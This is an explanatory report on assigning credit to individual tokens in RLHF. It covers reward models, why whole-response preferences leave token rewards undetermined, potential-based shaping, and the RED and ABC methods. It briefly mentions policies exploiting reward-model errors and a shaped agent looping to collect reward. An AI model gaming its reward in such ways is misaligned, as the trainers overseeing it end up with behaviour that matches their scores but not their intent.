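# Token-level credit assignment from preference models, and whether human raters can check it

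## Whole-response preferences and token rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. The approach grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of what developers call post-training, along with the imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

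A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the probability of each token separately. The rater, however, judges the response as a whole. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each token contributed to the outcome, and several methods now do this by giving every token its own numerical score, called a token reward. Raters do not supply these rewards, so a method has to compute them from something else, and a person reading the text may not be able to tell a correct reward from a wrong one.

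### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein*. One response is "Mary Shelley wrote it in 1818" and the other is "Mary Shelley wrote it in 1918". The novel came out in 1818, so the rater picks the first. The two responses and the rater's choice, called the label, form a preference pair. The label holds one bit of information because it records only whether the rater picked the first response or the second.

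The reward model turns many such bits into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt with a complete response and outputs one number. The link between that number and the rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the 1818 response a score of 2 and the 1918 response a score of −1. These scores are invented, as are all other scores and probabilities in this example. The difference is 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95, so the model gives the 1818 response about a 95% chance of being preferred.

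Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices probable. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.05 when the rater picks the 1818 response and about 3.05 when the rater picks the other one, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 99 would give the same 95%. This is why Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, shifted all their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also doesn't refer to individual words, so it doesn't determine how the 2 should be divided among them.

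Developers collect comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, so they asked them to choose the best of four texts instead. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields six to thirty-six pairs per ranking. Comparisons are noisy too, and the contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A score therefore describes what raters tend to choose, and the 95% above means the model predicts that raters will favour the response with the wrong century in one comparison out of twenty.

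### Where the score lands

The language model in training is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing the next token. Training it with a reward model requires deciding which token receives the score, and the standard choice is the last one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted that their reward model gave rewards only for entire summaries and none at intermediate steps. *Back to Basics* (2024) specifies that the score goes to the invisible marker that ends the model's response. In the example, the end marker therefore gets the 2, and the token "1818" gets zero even though it is, in the ordinary sense, the reason for the 2.

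There is one exception to the zeros. A policy that chases the learned score alone may find text that exploits the reward model's errors, so developers penalise it for drifting from a reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the same model. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write out the resulting token rewards, which in simplified notation are:

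- for every token before the last: −β × log(p / p₀)
- for the last token: the reward model's score − β × log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the policy gave the token, p₀ is the probability that the reference policy gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the text close to what the reward model saw in its own training.

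The drift penalty is literally a token reward, since it gives each token its own number, but that number doesn't measure quality. Suppose the reference policy split evenly between the two years, and the policy now writes "1818", the correct year, 70% of the time and "1918" 30% of the time. With β at 0.1, the correct year receives about −0.03 and the wrong year about +0.05, so the penalty favours the wrong answer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) state in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term only regularises and carries no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

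### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for problems in which a choice affects a reward that comes later, and they apply directly to text generation. The *state* is the prompt plus everything written so far. The *action* is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so nothing random happens between one choice and the next. The *value* of a state is the expected final reward if the policy keeps writing from there. The *advantage* of a token is the expected final reward after choosing it minus the value of the state before the choice.

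In the state "Mary Shelley wrote it in", with the same 70/30 split and no drift penalty, the value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. Choosing "1818" raises the expected reward to 2, an advantage of +0.9. Choosing "1918" lowers it to −1, an advantage of −2.1. The wrong year's advantage is larger in magnitude because that year is the less likely choice; weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages cancel. The year settles the outcome, so the end marker has an advantage of zero, even though its token reward is 2. Credit assignment has to trace the reward at the end marker back to the choice of year.

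The example also simplifies by treating each word and each year as one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a year such as "2024" may take one to four tokens, depending on how a model splits its text. If the years in the example were split into "18" + "18" and "19" + "18", the whole mistake would be in the first token, and the second token would be the same in both responses.

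Because the reward comes late, it affects how every token is trained. REINFORCE, the simplest method for training a policy, weights the adjustment to each token by the score of the complete response (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). When the policy writes the 1918 response and receives −1, training pushes down the probabilities of "Mary" and "Shelley" with the same weight as that of "1918".

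Repeated sampling partly fixes this problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization, now common in training for mathematical reasoning, samples several responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the standard deviation, and gives the result to every token in that response. Suppose three of four samples contain the right year and one contains the wrong year. The average score is 1.25, so each token of a correct response gets about +0.58 and each token of the wrong response gets about −1.73. "Mary" appears in all four, so its total is 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. The right year's total is positive and the wrong year's is negative, so the training signal falls on the year, as it should.

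That result depends on four responses that share their opening word for word. Longer responses diverge after a few tokens, so a good sentence in a bad response is penalized with no identical sentence in a good response to offset the penalty. The misplaced credit still averages out over enough samples, but longer responses require more of them. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that responses range from roughly 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, each trained on a single reward at the end.

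The older remedy is to learn the value of every unfinished response. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang and their colleagues all used, can do this by training a second network, the critic, and it computes each token's advantage from how the critic's estimate changes. A perfect critic would give "1818" an advantage of +0.9 at the first attempt, but a real critic has to learn from the same scores, which arrive only at the end of a response. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that the critic is usually trained to predict the final reward at every position, so states that differ greatly in progress receive nearly identical supervision. In a sampled 1918 response, the critic's target is −1 after "Mary" and −1 after "1918", and the critic needs many samples to learn that the first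 state was still promising. According to Shen and colleagues, observed final rewards are unbiased but noisy, while a critic's estimates are steadier but add the critic's own errors to every advantage.

Manvi and colleagues also illustrate a case that whole-response scores handle badly, regardless of response length. A model makes a mistake partway through a problem, corrects it, and reaches the right answer. The final reward is good, so a method that spreads it evenly across the response reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Their learned value function penalises the mistake and rewards the steps that fix it.

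### Three meanings of "credit"

So far, this report has used "credit" to mean advantage. Researchers also use the word for at least two other quantities, and a token reward that is correct under one meaning can be wrong under another.

One meaning of a token's credit is its influence on the reward model's score. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines this as the change in the final score when an empty padding token replaces the token and the rest of the response stays the same. Advantage is instead measured by fixing the text up to the token and letting the policy generate what follows.

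The other is a reader's judgment of whether the token is good, bad or neither in context, made without a reward model or policy.

Comparing the three on the example requires a few more invented numbers. The reward model gives the 1818 response 0.5 with "Shelley" blanked out, 1.9 with "in" blanked out, and 1.2 with the year missing. The policy always begins "Mary Shelley wrote it", then adds a date 80% of the time and otherwise stops. The undated response scores 1.6.

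| Token | Effect on the reward model's score | Advantage | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shelley" | +1.5 | 0 | good |
| "in" | +0.1 | −0.1 | neither |
| "1818" | +0.8 | +0.9 | good |
| "1918" | −2.2 | −2.1 | bad |

The distinction is clearer for "Shelley" and "in" than for the years. "Shelley" answers the user's question, and the score falls sharply without it, but its advantage is zero because the policy was certain to write it. No reader would object to "in", and the reward model slightly prefers the sentence with it. Its advantage is negative, though, because stopping would have been safer than committing to name a year, which the policy gets wrong 30% of the time.

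Suppose training continues until the policy writes "1818" 99% of the time. The advantage of "1818" falls from +0.9 to +0.03, and the advantage of "in" changes sign, from −0.1 to about +0.07, although the text, the reward model and the reader have not changed. An advantage depends on the policy at that point in training as well as on the token, so it is awkward to ask a person to confirm it by reading.

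The first two meanings take the reward model's score as given, a weakness the third lacks. If the reward model had learned to prefer the wrong year, its influence scores and the advantages computed from it would both favour "1918", and only a reader who knew the date would object.

Zhang warns against merging predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified number called credit, and asks researchers to state what they compare a token with and which policy writes the continuation. The confusion is older than language models. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two early systems that learned from people's reactions to single actions. TAMER used a reaction as a measure of the action's value, meaning the total reward to expect after it, while COACH used it as a measure of the action's advantage. In the example, marking "Shelley" as good would make sense as a judgment of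 value, because the expected reward after that token is 1.2, but not as a judgment of advantage, because the token's advantage is zero.

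## What preference data leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss uses one score for each complete response and no scores for its parts. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that, as a result, a reward model that minimises the loss on complete responses may give an unfinished response any score.

Prefix scores, which a reward model gives to the first part of a response, matter in practice because some methods use them to steer a language model as it writes, without changing its weights. At each step, the reward model scores the text so far with each candidate for the next token attached, and the method favours the candidates that score well. If prefix scores can be arbitrary, so can the steering and any token rewards computed from them.

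### Counting equations and unknowns

The proof gives every token a reward and treats a prefix score as the running total:

prefix score after token i = reward of token 1 + … + reward of token i

It then compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. The two *Frankenstein* responses, which score 2 and −1, share five tokens ("Mary", "Shelley", "wrote", "it", "in"). Each then has its own year and end marker, so there are nine token rewards in total. There are also nine prefixes, one ending at each token, and each prefix gives one equation. Training supplies only the scores of the two complete responses, which leaves seven prefix scores and nine token rewards unknown, or sixteen unknowns in nine equations. Whatever seven scores the unfinished prefixes are given, the equations yield token rewards that add up to 2 for one response and −1 for the other.

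This count overstates what the data determine, because a preference pair fixes only the difference of 3 between the two totals. More comparisons would not determine the prefix scores. A third response that credits Bram Stoker would add one new total and several new unfinished prefixes, each with a free score.

The four attributions below fit the pair equally well. "Wrote", "it" and "in" get 0 in all of them. Where a cell has two numbers, the one before the slash is for the 1818 response.

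| Attribution | "Mary Shelley" | Year | End marker | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0 | 2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / −1 |
| Name and year | 1 | 1 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / −1 |
| End marker only | 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / −1 | 2 / −1 |
| Reversed | 0 | −5 / +5 | +7 / −6 | 2 / −1 |

The loss is about 0.05 in every case. People can reasonably disagree about whether "Mary Shelley" deserves a reward of 0 or 1, but the pair of responses can't settle the question, because both name her and the reward for the year changes to compensate.

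Rashid and colleagues use the end-marker case as their extreme example. Every unfinished prefix scores zero, so the reward model gives no guidance until the last token, and the language model writes what it would have written without the reward model. In the running example, the reference policy is equally likely to write either year, so half the answers would have the wrong century. The reversed attribution is worse because it would steer the model towards "1918", and the −6 at the end marker would come too late to change the year.

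The theorem assumes that training uses only complete responses and that the reward model is flexible enough to score each prefix independently of the others. The proof shows that bad prefix scores are compatible with a perfect fit, but not how often a real network would produce them.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same freedom much earlier, when they tried to speed up training with extra rewards. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not punished for driving away. It ended up riding in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) recounts the case in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell that established which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

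Their answer is potential-based shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add this to the reward for each step:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Training on text usually has no discount, so γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in Φ. When these changes are added up over a whole response, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the prompt. If Φ is 0 at the end, every response to the same prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

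Shaping of this kind turns the "year only" attribution into "name and year" if Φ is 1 from when "Shelley" appears until the year does, and 0 everywhere else. "Shelley" then gains 1, the year loses 1, and nothing else changes. Setting Φ to −7 just after "1818" and to +6 just after "1918" gives the reversed attribution.

Any two attributions with the same totals differ by a potential Φ. Text grows only by adding tokens, so each prefix has a single history, and Φ at a prefix can be defined as the difference between the two attributions' running totals there. Φ is 0 at the start, before any token, and 0 at the end, because the totals agree. So for text, the free prefix scores in Rashid and colleagues' theorem are the same as the free potential of 1999.

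The 1999 guarantee covers Markov decision processes (the formal version of the states, actions and rewards introduced earlier) with finitely many states and actions. Without a discount, it also requires every episode to reach an end state where rewards stop and Φ is 0. A cap on response length ensures that every episode ends.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse with its qualification. A reward change must have the potential form, up to rescaling, only if it has to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. In a particular task, other changes can preserve it too. For example, lowering the 1918 response's total from −1 to −100 would still leave "1818" as the best answer. But unlike shaping, this change would raise the predicted preference for "1818" from 95% to practically 100%, which comparison data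 could reveal.

### What comparisons can tell apart

How much of a reward function can preference data recover, given unlimited data? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for several kinds of feedback. Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, so even an infinite dataset can't single out the true one. Their results for whole and partial trajectories (for text, whole and partial responses) come to this:

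| What the raters supply | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The exact score of every complete trajectory | Any potential that is 0 at every starting state |
| Choice frequencies for every pair of complete trajectories | Any potential with one shared value at every starting state |
| Error-free choices between complete trajectories | At least the same, plus the scale of the rewards |
| Choice frequencies for every pair of fragments | Nothing |

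Each row also leaves out the rewards for steps that the data could never contain.

Even if raters could give every response a perfect numerical score, token rewards would still be undetermined (top row). The problem comes from judging responses whole, not from noisy raters or from asking them for a choice instead of a number.

Noise in raters' choices helps determine how far apart two scores are. If raters choose the 1818 response 95% of the time, the gap between the scores has to be about 3. If they chose it every time, a gap of 30 would fit the ordering as well as a gap of 3. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Their analysis uses the Bradley-Terry formula with an adjustable scale, but real raters may well err in some other pattern.

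Comparing fragments removes the ambiguity because a fragment can be a single step or empty. But a rater would then have to judge how often "Shelley", at its position in the response, is better than an empty string. Rashid and colleagues concede that people find partial responses hard to compare. They instead train on prefixes that inherit the label of the whole response, a method discussed in the next section.

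The analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount below 1, and enough data to know each choice frequency exactly. Text has no discount, but the running-total argument above reaches the same conclusion without one. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also treats text without a discount, and proves that token rewards which differ by a potential produce identical preference probabilities. The proof requires both responses to start from the same prompt, so that the potential at the prompt cancels. Ordinary preference pairs meet this condition, but they are slightly less informative than the comparisons in the table because raters never compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt can have its own offset.

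In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use "feasible set" for the set of reward functions that fit the feedback. By their account, most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case error across the set, and measuring that error separately for each use of the reward. In the *Frankenstein* pair, the error depends heavily on the use. Every member of the set agrees on which response is better, so the worst-case error for that decision is zero. But the worst-case error in reporting the reward of "Shelley" is unlimited unless someone first restricts the size of token rewards, because the set contains attributions arbitrarily far from any number reported.

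Some evaluation measures can't detect the difference, by design. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of reward alignment based on preference orderings and proves that potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged. This is sensible for choosing a reward function for training, but it also means that "year only" and "reversed" would get the same score.

### Why shaping can still change training

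Even if shaping changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, token rewards can still be useful because they affect how well training estimates advantages.

Exact advantages are the same under every attribution in the table. In the earlier example, the policy writes "1818" 70% of the time after "Mary Shelley wrote it in". When rewards are spread over the tokens, the value of a state is the expected sum of the remaining rewards. Under "year only", this value is still 1.1, so "1818" keeps its advantage of 0.9. Under "name and year", the value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, so the advantage is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The wrong year has an advantage of −2.1 under both attributions.

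Skalse and colleagues prove the general case. For any policy, shaping lowers the value of a state and the expected reward after each possible action by the same amount, Φ, so the difference between them doesn't change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* derive the same result for episodes of fixed maximum length, which is the case closest to text. Rafailov and colleagues show that shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged when there is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

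A training method with exact advantages would make the same updates whichever attribution it used. Any gain from redistributing the reward must therefore come from how it affects the imperfect advantage estimates used in real training.

Suppose the critic starts training with an estimate of 0 for every unfinished response. A common estimate of a token's advantage is its own reward plus the change in the critic's estimate. Under "year only", the advantage estimates for the two years are +2 and −1, which have the right signs but the wrong sizes. Under "end marker only", both are 0, and the policy learns nothing about the year yet. Under the reversed attribution, they are −5 and +5, so training pushes the policy towards the wrong century. Once the critic has learned that an ending worth +7 follows "1818", the advantage estimate for that year becomes −5 + 7 − 1.1 = 0.9, which is correct. The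 damage done before then depends on how quickly the critic learns.

The ideal potential Φ is the value function itself. With this choice, "1818" receives +0.9, "1918" receives −2.1 and every other token receives 0. The token rewards are then the advantages, and a critic that estimates 0 everywhere is correct from the start. Klassen makes the corresponding point about the best policy's values and suggests that a good potential approximates them. But these values are unknown before training, which is meant to find them.

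*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) analyzes simple learners that store a separate estimate for each action in each state. It proves that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ added to its estimates. The two also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided those choices depend only on differences between the estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, or slow it down if the potential is bad. In some tasks where an agent must find a goal, estimates that start too low can make the search exponentially long. Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover large neural networks, but Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) still caution that a potential needs careful design with knowledge of the task, or it can hinder training.

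### The best policy is no test of an attribution

With enough training and a good enough critic, a developer who used the reversed attribution would get a model that writes "1818", even though the reward for that token would be −5 throughout. So neither a successful training run nor a proof that the token rewards preserve the best policy shows that those rewards are correct. Faster training is better evidence, but it suggests only that the rewards helped a particular critic at a particular stage, which they can do without matching any reader's view of which words were good.

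The offsetting reward must also be given before the response ends. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that a shaped reward can stop being safe when the rules that lead from one state to the next change. Appending tokens is a very stable rule, but a length limit can cut a response off before its end marker. If that happens just after the year, the reversed attribution gives +5 for "1918" and −5 for "1818", and no later reward offsets this. Φ is then not 0 at the end, as required, and the best policy writes the wrong date.

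Some kinds of credit can still be determined. The advantage of each token can be calculated from the policy and the scores of complete responses, as shown above. A token's influence on the reward model's score can also be measured by scoring the complete response with and without that token, though raters may never have seen anything like the altered text. But the scores of complete responses don't determine the reward of an individual token or a reader's judgment of it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction for learning from demonstrations. A wrong reward function is acceptable to someone who only wants to copy a behaviour, if it helps with the copying, but not to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

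### Shared parameters and the solutions they favour

One objection is that a reward model scores every sequence with the same network parameters, rather than storing a separate free number for each, so what it learns from complete responses also affects its scores for prefixes. A short complete answer such as "Mary Shelley wrote it" looks much like the opening of a longer one. To produce the reversed attribution, the network would have to favour "1918" until the end marker appeared and then reverse that preference, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce such a complicated pattern.

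Rashid and colleagues' own experiments provide evidence for this. They steered a small language model, GPT2-large, with prefix scores from a reward model trained only on complete summaries of Reddit posts. On 100 samples, the average reward measured by a separate model was 1.57 with steering and −0.11 without. Arbitrary prefix scores would be unlikely to produce that improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the steered model took the top-scoring token at each step while the unsteered one sampled from its most likely tokens, but the gap is several times the standard errors. In English-to-German translation, where both versions took the top token, steering lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) from 31.7 to 29.4. This result shows no benefit from steering, and because the reported uncertainties are over 3 points, steering may have had no effect.

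Even the good steering result is a weaker test of the token rewards than it seems, because steering only compares candidates for the same position. Suppose every two-token prefix scored 10 higher, and no complete response were that short. The model would write the same text, but the reward for the second token in each response would rise by 10 and the reward for the third would fall by 10.

A stricter limit on what the network can learn would reduce the ambiguity further. If each word had the same reward in every context, the *Frankenstein* pair would put the difference between the rewards for "1818" and "1918" at 3, and other pairs could determine the reward for "Shelley". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a more general restriction, using demonstrations instead of comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of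 known features, and the curvature of the loss then shows which combinations of weights the data identify. But a restriction gives the right answer only if it is true. "Shelley" is the right author for *Frankenstein* and the wrong one for *Dracula*, so a single reward for the word would be wrong in one context or the other.

Preferring simple solutions doesn't guarantee finding the true reward either. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring a person's goals and decision-making process together from behaviour. In that setting, a learner biased towards simplicity still faces degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but get the goals wrong. That problem is harder than fitting a reward model to comparisons, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that the simplest fit is the true one.

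The objection shows that prefix scores from a trained network are not noise, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are, and the objection doesn't show that the scores are correct. The raters' choices can't distinguish between attributions that fit the comparisons equally well, so the network's architecture, initial weights and training procedure determine which one it learns. High accuracy at predicting those choices is therefore evidence only about the total scores.

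## Credit from prefix scores and attention

Two methods from 2024 compute token rewards from an existing reward model without new labels or further training of that model. Reward redistribution (RED) scores the response after each token and gives that token the resulting change in score. Attention Based Credit (ABC) divides the final score among the tokens according to their attention weights in the reward model's last layer. The raters' choices can't be used to tell which attribution is better, so support for either has to come from an argument about how the reward model works or from better training results.

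### Differences between prefix scores

The main part of a reward model turns each token, together with the text before it, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A small final layer, the score head, converts the last hidden state into the score, and the other hidden states normally go unused. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the score head to all of them. One pass through the response then yields a prefix score after every token, and the token reward is the latest change:

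reward of token t = prefix score after token t − prefix score after token t − 1

For the first token, the score of the prompt alone takes the place of the earlier prefix score. Here are some invented prefix scores for the wrong answer about *Frankenstein*, with a few tokens grouped together:

| Text so far | Prefix score | Reward for the newest words |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0 | |
| "Mary Shelley" | 0.8 | +0.8 |
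| "Mary Shelley wrote it" | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| "Mary Shelley wrote it in" | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| "Mary Shelley wrote it in 1918", with end marker | −1 | −1.6 |

The rewards add up to −1, which is the response's score minus the prompt's, because the intermediate prefix scores cancel. RED is therefore potential-based shaping, where the potential Φ is the prefix score while the text is unfinished and 0 at the end.

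The largest penalty falls on the wrong year, as it should. But the word "in" loses 0.3 although it is not an error and would lose the same amount in the correct answer. The reward model may have penalized the text for stopping mid-sentence, or it may have learned that answers with dates are often wrong. Someone who sees only the −0.3 can't tell which explanation is right.

If each prefix score were the expected final score, the differences between successive scores would be the advantages calculated earlier, 0 for "Mary Shelley" and −0.1 for "in". Li and colleagues build on RUDDER, a 2019 method. According to Zhang, RUDDER trains a model to predict the final return from partial sequences and credits each step with the change in the prediction. RED also credits each step with the change in score, but it omits this training. Li and colleagues reason that a model which outputs the overall score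 at the end marker naturally provides a cumulative evaluation at each earlier step, but the theorem on arbitrary prefix scores shows that this doesn't follow.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) correctly describes RED's token credits as differences between successive prefix scores. Zhang's survey incorrectly describes RED as a small probe that learns token contributions from the hidden states by linear regression. Li and colleagues state that their method needs no additional training, and their equation and code contain no such probe.

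### Training with RED

Li and colleagues trained three open models from 2023 and 2024 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changing only how they distributed the reward. For question answering they used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. They call the responses human-labelled in the main text but say in the appendix that GPT-4 produced the rankings, so this reward model learned GPT-4's preferences. For summarisation they used people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the average reward-model score on test prompts.

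| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | −1.014 | 4.155 | not tested | 4.504 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
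| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | −3.022 | 0.623 | not tested | 1.668 |

RED has the highest score in every row, though its lead is tiny for LLaMA-7B summaries. GPT-4's verdicts on the question-answering responses are less clear. With LLaMA-7B, RED's responses beat the starting model's 59.5% of the time and lost 20.5% of the time, while ordinary PPO's won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. With LLaMA3-8B, RED won more often than PPO (44.5% against 38%) but also lost more often (31.5% against 25.5%), so its margin of wins over losses was nearly the same. With Qwen2.5-7B, RED's margin was slightly smaller than PPO's, at 5 points against 6.5. RED did better in a direct comparison on LLaMA3-8B, where GPT-4 preferred its responses 41% of the time and PPO's 29%.

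People also preferred RED's outputs to PPO's. Twenty participants answered ten questions for each dataset and could select more than one response. They selected RED's answers 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. For summaries, they selected RED's 46.5% of the time and PPO's 36.5%. The participants judged finished text, so their choices support the training method but not any particular token reward.

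A third experiment used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. With a version of PPO that adjusts the balance between the two during training, RED raised LLaMA-7B's helpfulness score from 1.382 to 1.549 and slightly reduced harm. With a simpler REINFORCE-style method and a fixed balance, it raised helpfulness from 1.326 to 2.270, but the harm score rose from 0.852 to 2.049 and the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

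Accurate token rewards may not explain the whole improvement. RED's policy moved much further from the reference policy early in training, and Li and colleagues found that higher rewards generally went with larger drift. They also ran a version that spreads the prompt's score evenly over the tokens so that the total matches ordinary PPO. In theory, this constant does not change the best policy. The two versions scored almost the same on training prompts (3.339 and 3.345), but 2.772 and 3.475 on test prompts. Such a large gap between theoretically equivalent versions suggests that smaller gaps in the table could come from details of training.

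In the most informative experiment, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token reward except the last, then adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. RED still outperformed training with a single reward at the end, even when the noise was as large as the normal spread of rewards within a response. This shows that RED is robust, as they argue, but it also confirms that a developer can get a better model from token rewards that are individually quite wrong.

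The gradient-based method in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* beat RED on all four evaluation measures in experiments on Qwen3-14B-Base, so RED is no longer the strongest method of its kind.

### Dividing the score by attention

ABC starts from the finished response. Inside a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, each position gathers information from other positions by taking a weighted sum:

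new vector at the final position = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is a vector computed at position i, and aᵢ is its attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Chan and colleagues take the last layer of the reward model, average the weights over its heads, and keep the ones used at the final token, where the model computes its score. They rescale these so that the weights on the response's own tokens add up to 1. Each token then receives its share of the score:

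reward of token t = share of token t × final score

The calculation costs almost nothing because the reward model computes the weights anyway, although both models must split text into the same tokens. Suppose the shares are identical for the two *Frankenstein* answers:

| | "Mary Shelley" | "wrote it" | "in" | Year | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
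| Reward in the 1818 answer (score 2) | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.90 | +0.20 |
| Reward in the 1918 answer (score −1) | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.10 |

Every token in the wrong answer gets a negative reward, including the correct name, because each token's reward is a positive share of a negative score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note that a response with both good and bad parts will tend to score near zero, so the misplaced rewards will at least be small.

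The sign of ABC's rewards is also partly arbitrary, because the raters' choices determine only the differences between scores. If the reward model scored everything 3 points higher, the wrong answer would score 2, and ABC would give a positive reward to every token in it, including "1918". RED's rewards would stay the same, because the prompt's score would also rise by 3.

Giving tokens the same sign may not harm training. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* reports an experiment that divided each reasoning step's score among its tokens. Rewarding helpful tokens and penalising harmful ones did worse than using only the size of each token's influence. The experiment used a different measure of influence, but it shows that more faithful signs don't always improve training.

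### Does attention measure contribution?

Chan and colleagues treat attention weights as a form of attribution, so the tokens the reward model attends to more should get more of the reward. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who propose a competing method in *SCAR*, disagree. They cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* and argue that the attention mechanism doesn't guarantee a fair division of credit. They add that much of the processing behind a score happens in earlier layers, which ABC does not use.

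The weighted sum above illustrates both objections. A token's effect depends on its vector as well as its weight, so a heavily weighted token may add very little to the score, or may lower it. Also, by the last layer, the vector at one position can already contain information from many others. Cao and colleagues show a film review in which ABC gives substantial credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. The full stop's vector may summarise the sentence before it. If so, the reward model does use that vector, but the credit belongs to the tokens it summarises.

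Chan and colleagues compared ABC with an even split on three tasks. This is a fairer test than a single example, because an even split has the same total but no information about which tokens matter. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and model | ABC | Whole score at the end | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
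| Reddit summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
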